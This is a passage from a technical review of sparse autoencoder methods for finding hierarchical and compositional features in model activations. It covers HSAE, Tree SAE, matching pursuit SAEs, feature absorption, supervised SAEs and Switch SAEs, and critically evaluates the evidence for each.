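| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 77% | 66% | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 80% | 73% | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 35% | 31% | 28.7 | 46.4 |

HSAE does better everywhere, though we should expect some improvement because its loss rewards parents and children for fitting together. Its remaining errors are still large, with 21 wrong predictions when about 50 latents are active at a level. On Qwen3-4B, a child is active without its parent about two-thirds of the time. This result suggests that HSAE's ability to recover a hierarchy depends a good deal on the model, although Luo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't.

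As a check on meaning, another language model, Qwen3-Max, was shown texts that activated each latent in 5,000 parent-child pairs. It judged more of HSAE's pairs than of the baseline's to be a general concept and a more specific one. This is better evidence than coverage, because the training loss doesn't directly optimise for these judgements. However, the prompt didn't specify which latent was the parent, so a pair whose parent was the more specific concept could pass.

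Removing parts of the method shows where the improvement comes from. On layer 13, these were the numbers of wrong predictions:

| Version | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |
| HSAE without the structural loss | 29.7 |
| HSAE with links fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| HSAE with a parent for every latent | 24.0 |
| HSAE with at most two children per parent | 22.8 |
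| HSAE without random swaps | 22.2 |
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |

The structural loss matters most. Revising the links helps too, but an HSAE that stops revising them early keeps about four-fifths of the improvement over the baseline. The similarity measure hardly matters, since decoder directions or co-activation work about as well as encoder weights. Luo and colleagues take the result for two children per parent as a sign that concepts in language models naturally have more than two branches. But the difference is small, and with an average of 1.6 children per parent, the experiment allows little wide branching.

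HSAE's individual levels are about as good as ordinary SAEs. At 16,384 latents, HSAE explained 71.0% of the variance and the baseline 71.2%. SAEBench's absorption score, where lower is better, was 0.078 for HSAE and 0.156 for the baseline. At 2,048 latents, both showed little absorption, and the baseline did slightly better. Luo and colleagues didn't design HSAE to reduce absorption, and they point to a similar effect in Matryoshka SAEs. It isn't obvious why HSAE has this effect, because the score concerns latents within one level and HSAE only links latents across levels.

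The hierarchy did not make attributes easier to separate. On RAVEL, a benchmark for disentangling what a model represents, HSAE scored lower than the baseline at three of the four sizes and the same at the fourth. It also scored slightly lower at three of the four sizes on spurious correlation removal, the erasure test that Bussmann and colleagues used.

### Why activation coverage is not enough

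Cao and colleagues argue that high coverage isn't enough to show that one latent is the parent of another, even though a child concept implies its parent. The simplest problem is that a latent can have high coverage just because it is active often. If two latents are unrelated, the coverage equals the share of all inputs on which the supposed parent is active, so a latent active on 99% of tokens covers about 99% of any unrelated latent's activations. They found such a latent, which they call a "PCA feature", with perfect coverage of ten supposed children. Its direction had little in common with any of the children's concepts.

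Excluding very frequent latents doesn't solve the problem. In one SAE, a latent for time had high coverage of a supposed child that was active on party names, which aren't a kind of time. In a Matryoshka SAE, two supposed children of the same latent both had coverage above 98%, but only one was related to it in meaning. The parent was only weakly active on the other, apparently by accident. Coverage counts any activation above zero, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

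Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which tests whether the parent helps to represent the child's concept:

1. They train a linear probe to predict when the child latent is active, which gives a direction for the child's concept.
2. They compare this direction with every latent in the dictionary.
3. The pair passes if both the parent and the child are among the five latents that match the direction best.

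The condition rejects the party-name latent as a child of the time latent. In the corgi example, a parent should pass because p is part of p + c, the vector for a corgi. But how much of p ends up in the probe depends on the inputs that aren't corgis. Suppose the probe direction is the average vector for corgis minus the average vector for all other inputs, and a fraction f of those inputs are other dogs. The direction is then (1 − f)p + c. Its cosine with p is 0.67 if f is 10%, but 0.01 if f is 99%.

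This explains why the condition rejects latents that are active almost everywhere. It also means that a real parent could fail if its concept is very common. A probe could ignore p, because c occurs only in corgis and is enough to identify them. Failing the condition is therefore weaker evidence against a pair than passing is for it.

The reconstruction condition can't replace coverage either. Another child of the time latent responds to "Monday". The time latent ranked third among the latents that best matched the probe for Monday, and a latent for number prefixes, which is active on "Mon" and "Poly", ranked second. By direction alone, the prefix latent would be a better parent for Monday than the time latent, so coverage is needed to rule it out.

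In practice, the two conditions often agree. Cao and colleagues took 100 parent latents from flat TopK SAEs and ranked the 20 best-covered children of each. On average, children with higher coverage also met the reconstruction condition more often. Coverage is a reasonable way to find candidate parent-child pairs, but high coverage isn't enough to confirm a particular pair.

### How Tree SAE connects parents and children

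Tree SAE puts all its latents in one dictionary and divides them into levels, which Cao and colleagues call "privilege layers". Each level after the first has an allocation vector, which lists the parent of every latent on that level. The parent can be on any earlier level. There is also a root, which places no restriction on its children.

A gate makes each child depend on its parent. If uᵢ is the activation that latent i would otherwise have, then

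zᵢ = uᵢ if the parent of i is active, and 0 otherwise

Each level also has its own limit on the number of active latents. The reconstruction loss adds up the levels one at a time:

L_recon = Σₗ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖²

Here x̂ₗ is what level l contributes to the reconstruction. This is the Matryoshka loss with the levels as prefixes, so a child only has to reconstruct what its parents do not.

The gate increases the loss from absorption. Suppose that the dog latent is on the first level and the corgi latent is its child on the second. If both latents are active on a corgi, the total loss is 1, as in the earlier Matryoshka example. If the dog latent is inactive, the total loss rises to 2 in the Matryoshka SAE. In a Tree SAE, it rises to 4, because the inactive dog latent also switches off the corgi latent, which leaves an error of 2 at both stages. The gate adds no such penalty for absorption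 between latents on the same level or under different parents.

The gate also guarantees that every parent in the tree has perfect coverage of its children, so perfect coverage isn't evidence that the tree is meaningful. The loss trains a child to reconstruct whatever is left of the activation when its parent is active, which may have little to do with the parent. Grandien and colleagues found this problem in H-SAE on image data, where the gate made parents and children activate together without giving the hierarchy a clear meaning. They didn't test HSAE or Tree SAE.

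### Moving dead children to new parents

A gate can leave many latents dead. If a parent is rarely active, its children receive little training, and some never become active. Tree SAE moves dead children to parents that give them more opportunity to train.

Tree SAE gives each parent p a capacity Cₚ, which is the total training loss on the inputs where p was active. A high capacity means the parent is often active, the SAE reconstructs those inputs badly, or both. If p has kₚ children, each child's share of the capacity is Cₚ/kₚ. Tree SAE looks for the numbers of children that make the smallest share as large as possible. It finds them by assigning children one at a time, always to the parent with the highest Cₚ/(kₚ + 1).

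With capacities of 12, 6 and 3 and seven children to place, the parents get four, two and one, and every payoff is 3. The D'Hondt method uses the same arithmetic to divide parliamentary seats among parties. Parents that are active on fewer than one in 50,000 tokens get no children. Tree SAE then moves dead latents, which have been inactive for 10 million tokens, to parents that have fewer children than their allotted number. The first move comes after 3,000 training steps, and the intervals between moves then grow longer. Halfway through training, any latents that are still dead move to the root, where they can activate freely.

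A dead latent goes to the first parent with a free place, regardless of what that parent represents, and then learns something useful there. A latent that is already active stays where it is. The capacity rule also gives the most children to the most frequently active latents, although a parent-child link is least meaningful for them. If two parents have the same average loss but one is active 100 times as often, it has 100 times the capacity and should get about 100 times as many children.

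Moving latents reduces the number of dead ones. In a test with four levels and an L0 of 32, the share of dead latents fell to almost zero on every level after 40,000 steps. Without the moves, 8% of the latents on the third level were dead. Both versions used an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the SAE missed. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues applied that loss only to the first level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

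### Tree SAE on GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues trained their main SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Each SAE had 24,576 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. They compared Tree SAEs of two and four levels with TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and with a design that selects latents one at a time. L0 ranged from 32 to 80. In the Tree SAEs, most of the active latents were on the first level. For example, the four-level Tree SAE with an L0 of 32 had 21 active latents on the first level, then 5, 4 and 2 on the levels below.

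To compare hierarchies, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each dictionary, looked at up to five children of each, and measured how many pairs met the reconstruction condition. Flat and Matryoshka SAEs have no built-in links between parents and children, so they found children by searching for latents with similar activations. Tree SAEs had substantially more successful pairs than the other designs, even when the researchers ignored the tree and used the same search for every SAE. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from having built-in links, though these worked slightly better than the search.

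Even so, some of the tree's own pairs failed the condition. The test also somewhat favours Tree SAE, because its loss trains children to complete their parents' reconstructions, which is close to what the condition measures. Human judgements of the pairs, or a comparison with a known hierarchy such as WordNet, would be more independent evidence. The published examples are mixed. One parent responds to adjectives before nouns, and its children respond to particular kinds, such as "subsequent" and "various". Another responds to organisations and the context around them, and one of its children responds to company names.

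On the standard measures, Tree SAE did about as well as a Matryoshka SAE:

| Measure | Against TopK | Against Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting and absorption | better | similar |
| Similarity between decoder directions | much lower | slightly higher |
| Reconstruction | better | better |
| Interpretability of single latents | similar, better at an L0 of 80 | similar |

Lower similarity between decoder directions is better, because similar directions can be a sign of combined latents, such as "red triangle". Tree SAE's advantage over Matryoshka SAEs was largest in small dictionaries. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAE had less splitting and absorption, but with 49,000 the two were roughly equal.

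Cao and colleagues also checked whether children of the same parent respond to different things. Siblings were active together only 1.0% to 2.8% of the time, which they interpret as diversity, but the limits on how many latents can be active could produce much the same result. In the four-level SAE with an L0 of 32, only five second-level latents can be active at once across all first-level parents, so two children of the same parent can rarely be active together. The rate did rise as L0 increased. A low rate also isn't desirable for attributes that overlap, such as a dog's breed and age.

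### What is fixed and what is learned?

Both designs still leave much of the hierarchy to the designer:

| | HSAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | number and size of levels, share of latents without a parent | number and size of levels, active latents per level |
| Learned | which latents belong together | how many children each parent has, and what they represent |
| How a link changes | a latent moves to the most similar parent | a dead latent moves to a parent with a free place |
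| Child active without its parent | possible | impossible |
| What a child adds to the reconstruction | the whole concept | what its parents have missed |

HSAE comes closer than Tree SAE to discovering a tree, because it lets the latents form and then links similar ones. But it doesn't strictly enforce those links, whereas Tree SAE guarantees that a child is active only when its parent is. Many of Tree SAE's links start as empty slots, though, and become meaningful only if training fills them well. Using HSAE's similarity rule to choose parents and Tree SAE's gate to enforce the links might work better, but neither paper tests this. *SAE++* (2026) instead builds the tree from the bottom up, training each higher SAE on the decoder directions of the level below.

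The fixed depth probably fits real concepts poorly, and Luo and colleagues list it as a limitation because some concepts have many levels of detail and others have few. They also leave open whether the remaining mismatches between parents and children come from the method or from activity in the model that isn't hierarchical. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) replaces the tree with a learned graph in which a latent can have several parents.

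## Does extracting features one at a time recover a hierarchy?

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), whose sequential encoder chooses each latent to fit the part of the input that earlier latents have not reconstructed. The designs covered so far compute every latent's activation from the original input. The MP-SAE recovered an artificial hierarchy exactly, and it reconstructs real activations better than other SAEs. In real models, however, later studies found more absorption than in a flat SAE and almost no hierarchy.

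### Three steps of matching pursuit

Matching pursuit is a signal-processing method from 1993. MP-SAE uses it as the encoder and has no separate encoder weights. It starts with a remainder r, which is the input x minus a constant vector, and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the dot product dᵢ·r for every latent i, and choose the latent j with the largest one.
2. Add this dot product to latent j's activation.
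3. Subtract (dⱼ·r)dⱼ from r.

Suppose a dictionary has three directions: (1, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 1, 0) for "corgi given dog" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "terrier given dog". The two breed directions have a cosine of 0.6. The input x = (5, 3, 1) represents a corgi, and the final 1 is interference from unrelated concepts.

| Step | Dog score | Corgi score | Terrier score | Remainder after subtraction | Squared error |
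|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5** | 3 | 2.6 | (0, 3, 1) | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | **3** | 2.6 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | **0.8** | (0, −0.48, 0.36) | 0.36 |

Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the chosen score (25, then 9, then 0.64), so an extra step never makes the reconstruction worse. The remainder is perpendicular to the direction just subtracted, but not necessarily to earlier ones. After step 3, for example, its score on the corgi direction is −0.48. A variant in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) chooses the direction whose score has the largest absolute value, so a fourth step could correct this with a negative activation.

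### Why one pass struggles with similar directions

A TopK SAE whose encoder weights equal its decoder directions would compute scores of 5, 3 and 2.6 from the same input. With k = 2, it does as well as two steps of matching pursuit. With k = 3, it reconstructs (5, 4.56, 2.08), and the squared error rises from 1 to 3.6. The error rises because 1.8 (0.6 × 3) of the terrier latent's 2.6 comes from the corgi part of the input, which the corgi latent already accounts for. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes its own one-pass encoder as the first step of matching pursuit applied to all latents at once.

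Training can give the encoder separate weights that compensate for such overlaps, but the same weights have to work for every input. A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), points out that theory guarantees recovery in one pass only when all the directions are nearly perpendicular.

Independent evidence supports this concern. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with about 3,000 known features in 768 dimensions. When they kept the learned dictionary but optimised the activations separately for each input, the correlation with the true activations rose from 0.86 to 0.95, and the explained variance from 81% to 92%. But with about 12,000 features, the SAE had learned a poor dictionary, and optimising the activations did not improve the correlation.

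Costa and colleagues expect similar directions to be common among nested concepts. They build on Park and colleagues' finding that a parent is perpendicular to whatever distinguishes its children, and define a dictionary as conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever latents i and j are on different levels of the hierarchy

Latents on the same level can have any degree of similarity. The dictionary of dog, corgi and terrier meets this definition. Matching pursuit suits the definition well, because subtracting the dog direction leaves the information about breeds unchanged, and subtracting one breed then removes its overlap with the others. But the procedure doesn't enforce the definition. In the example, it chose the terrier latent right after the similar corgi latent.

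### Recovering an artificial tree

Costa and colleagues tested MP-SAE on a version of Bussmann and colleagues' artificial tree. The tree has 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven are at the top level, and three of those have three children each. Only one child of a parent can be present at a time. The researchers varied the cosine between features on the same level.

At cosines of 0 and 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the directions and activations of all features. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other, and two of the four runs shown for a cosine of 0 failed. At 0.6, MP-SAE recovered only some of the similarity between siblings. At 0.9, every design did badly, and MP-SAE kept the levels apart but sacrificed the similarities within them.

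MP-SAE clearly succeeded, but unlike the other SAEs, it had no sparsity target. The researchers tuned the others to an average of 1.36 active latents, the true number. MP-SAE could keep adding latents until the remainder's length fell below 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. Using fewer latents by merging a parent and a child therefore gave it no advantage.

Merging parent and child would even have made reconstruction less accurate, because their strengths varied. Suppose a corgi has activation 1.5p + 1.2c, and the dictionary contains p and the absorbing direction (p + c)/√2. Matching pursuit first chooses the combined latent, then p, leaving −0.15c, which no positive activation can remove. With p and c as separate latents, it reaches zero error. The stopping rule also relies on clean data. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, superposition is unnecessary, so the remainder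 can shrink to almost nothing once the right latents are active.

### Reconstruction on real models

For real activations, the researchers used a fixed number of steps. They trained SAEs on four image models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT), using ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. At the same L0, MP-SAE explained more variance than flat SAEs on all four.

Grandien and colleagues later found the same advantage in SAEs with about 6,000 latents, 64 of them active. These are the shares of variance left unexplained, with Gemma-4 E2B, a multimodal model from Google, as the third source of activations:

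| Activations | MP-SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 6.1% | 11.0% | 10.7% |
| DINOv2 | 14.2% | 20.3% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-4 E2B, image patches | 14.5% | 19.2% | 21.5% |

MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights, which halves its number of parameters. But it has to score the dictionary again at every step. If this is done directly, 64 steps take about 64 times as many multiplications as one pass.

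Extracting features one at a time also lets users change the number of active latents after training. On DINOv2, MP-SAE's error kept falling with more steps, while ReLU SAEs stopped improving and TopK SAEs could get worse when k was well above its training value, as in the example above. On a small language model trained on TinyStories, with SAEs trained at 100 active latents, MP-SAE's error kept falling beyond 100 while TopK's rose sharply. Early in training, however, adding steps eventually stopped reducing MP-SAE's error too. More steps are guaranteed only not to increase the error, and whether they reduce it depends on the dictionary. Zaigrajew and colleagues had to train at several sparsity levels to get similar flexibility.

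### Coarse to fine is not general to specific

In the companion paper, Costa and colleagues look for a hierarchy in the order in which MP-SAE selects its latents. They trained an SAE with 1,000 latents and ten steps on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The latents selected first tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes. For one image of a zero with a stroke inside it, two latents were enough to reconstruct the overall shape. The researchers take this as a hint of hierarchy.

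This is a hierarchy of detail, though, rather than of general and specific concepts. A whole zero is more specific than a curved stroke, which can occur in several digits. MP-SAE also tended to choose the latents with the highest average activations first, and these were active slightly less often than the others. A parent concept, however, has to occur at least as often as any of its children.

Costa and colleagues also studied concepts shared between images and text. Flat SAEs trained on CLIP tend to learn separate latents for the two. The researchers trained SAEs on photographs and their captions, and scored each latent by its average activation on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and text. Flat SAEs mostly had scores near 0 or 1, while MP-SAE had many in between. The researchers suggest that once the first steps have removed what is specific to images or text, the remainder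 contains what the two share. This is plausible, but the score doesn't measure whether a latent has the same meaning in both. A latent that is active on pictures of zebras and captions about kitchens could also score 0.5.

### More absorption than in a flat SAE

In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, MP-SAE had the best reconstruction of all the designs but did significantly worse than a TopK SAE on feature splitting and absorption. Its latents were also harder to interpret, especially at higher L0, and their directions were more similar to one another. The similarity is partly intended, since MP-SAE is meant to cope with similar directions, but the splitting, absorption and interpretability results are still weaknesses.

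The corgi example suggests why absorption gets worse. Suppose again that a corgi is p + c and the dictionary contains p and (p + c)/√2. The combined latent scores 1.41 and the dog latent scores 1, so matching pursuit chooses the combined latent. This leaves a residual of zero, so the dog latent stays inactive. A flat SAE has to learn encoder weights that keep the dog latent inactive on corgis, but in an MP-SAE this happens automatically. Limiting the number of steps also rewards absorption, just as limiting the number of active latents does in a BatchTopK SAE. Cao and colleagues' experiment had a step limit, but the artificial tree experiment did not.

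Interference may be a second cause. *SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, about two-thirds of them arranged in trees. MP-SAE improved its reconstruction by fitting the interference between features, without learning the features themselves. Step 3 of the first example shows how this can happen. The terrier latent becomes active and reduces the error, although the input contains no terrier. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the benchmark's data poorly but matched its true features most closely.

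In other SAE designs too, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the learned concepts are correct. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance in artificial data, yet recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features.

*SynthSAEBench* suggests that more expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way, but Choi and colleagues' method is a counterexample. It also takes many steps per input, but it adjusts all the activations together instead of choosing latents one by one. It recovered nearly all the features in 16 artificial settings, including some where existing SAEs did badly. Choosing latents greedily may therefore be more of a problem than taking repeated steps. However, the features in these data occurred independently, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method avoids absorption when concepts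 nest.

### What does an empty graph mean?

Grandien and colleagues looked for a hierarchy by linking two latents if one was active in at least about 90% of the cases where the other was. On CLIP, this produced a graph of about 2,100 latents for the TopK SAE and an empty graph for MP-SAE. On Gemma-4, two of three MP-SAE runs produced a single parent with hundreds of children, and the third produced nothing. The researchers think this is probably because matching pursuit makes similar latents less likely to be active together.

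Costa and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They found that the directions in MP-SAE's dictionary were more similar to one another than those in flat SAEs' dictionaries, but that the latents it used for any one input were less similar. An MP-SAE could therefore have one latent for dogs and another for corgis, with the dog direction included in the corgi latent's direction, and seldom use both on the same input. A graph built from joint activations would then not show the relation, even though it is present in the decoder directions.

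The method would, however, detect the kind of hierarchy in the artificial tree, where parent and child have perpendicular directions and MP-SAE activated both whenever the child was present. If MP-SAE had learned many such pairs on CLIP, the graph should have contained them. The empty graph therefore counts against the idea that MP-SAE finds conditionally orthogonal hierarchies in real models. It is compatible with the result on the artificial tree, which shows what the encoder can do when the data fit its assumptions and it can use as many latents as it needs. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a way to study those assumptions, not as a superior SAE, and warn that it may suit flat or entangled concepts poorly.

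Grandien and colleagues also tried linking latents by comparing how strongly they are active. On CLIP, this produced a graph of about 500 latents for MP-SAE, but the parent was active in only 12% of the cases where its child was. The child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of pairs, so the hierarchy was almost entirely inverted. When both latents were active, the parent was nearly always stronger. This resembles the result on handwritten digits, where the strongest latents represented whole digits rather than the strokes that digits share.

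Both graphs depend on activations, so a hierarchy could still exist in the decoder directions alone. Comparing those directions with known categories, such as the nouns in WordNet, would test for this more directly.

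## How can attributes that overlap without nesting be separated?

A tennis racket falls under both "tennis" and "racket". Neither concept contains the other, because tennis involves much besides rackets and badminton players use rackets too. A tree that allows one parent per latent has to put "tennis racket" under one of them and lose the link to the other. In a Tree SAE, for example, a tennis-racket latent under "tennis" and a badminton-racket latent under "badminton" would each have to supply the racket part separately.

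"Red triangle", by contrast, adds nothing to "red" and "triangular", so a dictionary that has both doesn't need a third latent for it.

Some remedies divide the dictionary into branches, using labels or a trained router. Another lets a latent have several parents. ("Multi-branch sparse autoencoder" does not seem to be the established name of any particular design.)

### One latent for two attributes

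Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Six latents can describe all the inputs, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do the same with only one active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain feature composition, in which an SAE learns latents for combinations of attributes instead of the attributes themselves. A combined latent lowers the sparsity penalty, as absorption does when the input is a corgi.

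Unlike absorption, composition uses many latents, because the number of combinations multiplies with each new kind of attribute. When a dictionary has a few spare latents, using them for the most common combinations lowers the average penalty most, so composition should increase with dictionary size.

Leask and colleagues looked for this in eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some latents lowered the error because they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE had no similar latent. Others raised the error because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which the combined SAE then counted twice. Some of these redundant latents resembled several latents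 in the smaller SAE, as a "red triangle" latent would resemble both a "red" latent and a "triangle" latent.

To take such latents apart, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. Bussmann and colleagues used the same method to compare Matryoshka and flat SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and reconstructed each direction from four of them on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

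In one test, GPT-4o-mini had to pick a latent from five options using descriptions of its meta-latents. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents with the closest ordinary latents and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, its reconstructions became only slightly worse.

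Latents in large dictionaries share parts that look like latents from small dictionaries, but the large dictionary may still need the combined latents. If a latent represented only a combination of parts, its meta-latents should reconstruct its direction almost completely, but on average they explained only 55% of the variance. The rest could be error, or it could be information specific to the latent, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. In the second case, "Einstein" is more like "tennis racket" than "red triangle", and the dictionary needs a latent for it.

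### Using labels to define the branches

If the attributes are labelled, training can assign each one to a particular part of the representation. An early example, *DualDis* (Robert, Thome and Cord, 2019), uses an autoencoder without sparsity, in which a shared encoder feeds two branches. For photographs of faces, one branch represents the person's identity and the other represents visual attributes, such as hairstyle and expression. A decoder rebuilds the image from both.

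A classifier on each branch trains that branch to contain the right information, either identity or attributes. Two adversarial classifiers learn to predict attributes from the identity branch and identity from the attribute branch, while the encoder learns to make them fail. For example, if a person wears glasses, the encoder's loss is lower when the adversarial classifier on the identity branch predicts "no glasses".

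Robert and colleagues tested DualDis on two sets of photographs of faces (CelebA and Yale-B) and one of toys (NORB). In Yale-B the attribute is the position of the light, and in NORB the attributes are lighting and camera position. The control has both branches, the decoder and all the labels, but no adversarial training. These are the accuracies of classifiers on the wrong branch, where lower is better:

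| Dataset | Identity or category from attribute branch, control | Same, DualDis | Attributes from identity or category branch, control | Same, DualDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 11.5% | 2.7% | 90.5% | 85.1% |
| Yale-B | 20.0% | 1.2% | 53.9% | 26.6% |
| NORB | 89.3% | 19.3% | 77.8% | 69.5% |

The attribute branch lost nearly all information about identity or category. NORB has five categories, so 19.3% is no better than guessing. Removing attributes from the other branch worked less well, although those numbers are harder to interpret because a classifier can often be right by guessing the more common value of each attribute. CelebA's attributes include "male", which rarely differs between photographs of the same person, so no training method can remove it from a branch that identifies the person.

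The table may overstate DualDis's performance, because its scores come from the same classifiers that the encoder was trained to fool. A new classifier might recover more information. DualDis also separates identity only from attributes as a group. Attributes such as smiles and glasses share a branch, where an extra loss term encourages their directions to be perpendicular.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further and reserve a block of latents for every named concept. They trained on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, each with a list of its concepts, such as blond hair, blue eyes or holding a gun. Each concept gets ten latents, which are zero unless the prompt contains it. The model reconstructs the generator's internal vector for a prompt as

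x̂ = Σₖ Wₖσ(yₖ)

The sum runs over the concepts in the prompt. The vector yₖ holds the ten learned activations for concept k, Wₖ holds their decoder directions, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. There is no encoder. There is also no sparsity penalty, since the labels determine which latents are active.

Composition can't occur in this design, because there is no latent for "blond with blue eyes". Each concept has ten latents, but one could do the same job, because a concept has the same activations in every prompt and Wₖσ(yₖ) is therefore a single fixed vector. In effect, the method is a linear regression of the prompt vectors on the lists of concepts. El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks could separate concepts more finely, but in this version larger blocks can't represent anything new.

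The regression view also shows which edits the data can support. If two concepts always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their vectors. Similarly, if every prompt has exactly one hair colour and one eye colour, we can add any vector to every hair-colour vector and subtract it from every eye-colour vector without changing any reconstruction. This changes the result of removing hair colour altogether, but not of swapping brown hair for blond, which depends only on the difference between the two hair-colour vectors.

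The paper's best evidence comes from such swaps. El Harzli and colleagues changed the hair colour of characters with blue eyes, in scenes where the training prompts had no blond, blue-eyed characters. They looked at more than 50 images, and the hair colour was right in all of them. They note that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. The method also can't discover a concept that nobody has listed.

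### Does sparsity alone give each attribute its own latents?

The Attribute SAE of Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, does not reserve latents for particular attributes. It is a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents, of which 128 can be active at once. Ye and colleagues trained it on the text vectors that guide another image generator, SDXL, using prompts about 52 facial attributes. They write that each attribute activates "a minimal and distinct set of neurons" (SAE latents).

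To make a face smile, the Attribute SAE method encodes the word "smile", multiplies the resulting activations by a chosen strength λ, decodes them, and adds the result to the prompt's vector. It was compared with two methods that train a separate control for each attribute. An image-and-text model rated the edited images on a five-point scale, and a face-recognition model checked whether the person still looked the same. When two attributes were changed at once, the Attribute SAE had the highest rating for all three pairs tested and preserved identity best for two of them. For single attributes, it had the highest rating only for "old".

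These results show that the edits work reasonably well, but they don't test the claim about distinct sets. Each edit uses all the active latents for a word together, so it would work equally well if "smile" and "old" shared many of them. One figure shows different latents responding to smiling and non-smiling prompts, but that is only one contrast among 52 attributes. The results also don't show that the number of latents is minimal, since the limit of 128 was a design choice.

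Counting the shared latents for each pair of attributes would be an easy check. Two random sets of 128 would share only 0.5 latents on average (128² / 32,768), so any substantial overlap would stand out.

Ye and colleagues also compared their edits with adding the raw text vector x for an attribute. The SAE edits had a better average rating (4.20 against 3.99) and a better identity score (0.70 against 0.50). Some or all of this improvement might come from subtracting a constant, which doesn't require an SAE, rather than from the SAE isolating the attribute. The SAE reconstructs the vector for "smile" as its decoded latents plus a constant vector b, and the edit leaves out b. If the reconstruction is accurate, the edit adds roughly λ(x − b). Adding λ(x − b) directly would therefore be a better control.

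### Routing inputs to experts

A Switch SAE also divides its latents into groups, but mainly to save computation. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split the dictionary into several smaller TopK SAEs, called experts. For each input x, a router computes a probability for every expert:

p(x) = softmax(R(x − r))

R is a matrix with one row per expert, r is a vector of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the most probable expert processes the input, and the Switch SAE multiplies that expert's output by its probability so that training can adjust the router.

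Without further pressure, the router might send most inputs to a few experts. A second loss term therefore encourages an even split:

L_balance = N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of inputs that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is its average probability. With four experts, an even split gives 1, and sending every input to one expert with certainty gives 4.

This arrangement works poorly for overlapping attributes. If one expert represented colours and another represented shapes, a red triangle would need both, but only one can run. Each expert therefore has to represent everything about the inputs it receives. If the router sorted inputs by colour, every expert would need its own latents for all the shapes. With ten colours and ten shapes, that makes 110 latents, the same number as in a tree that sorts by colour first.

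Mudide and colleagues found that about 5% to 10% of latents in Switch SAEs trained on GPT-2 small had a near copy (cosine similarity above 0.9), compared with none in a flat TopK SAE. These duplicates probably explain why a Switch SAE reconstructs slightly worse than a flat SAE with the same number of latents. But the Switch SAE can often reach the same error with about a tenth of the training computation.

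The experts specialise to some extent. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts, some had fairly distinctive latents while others closely resembled each other, but every pair of experts was more alike than random groups of latents from a flat SAE. Mudide and colleagues did not test whether any expert corresponds to a family of concepts. The loss gives little reason to expect this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction and an even workload, whereas families of concepts differ greatly in how often they occur. Running several experts at once, which the researchers suggest for other reasons, would at least make separate colour and shape experts possible.

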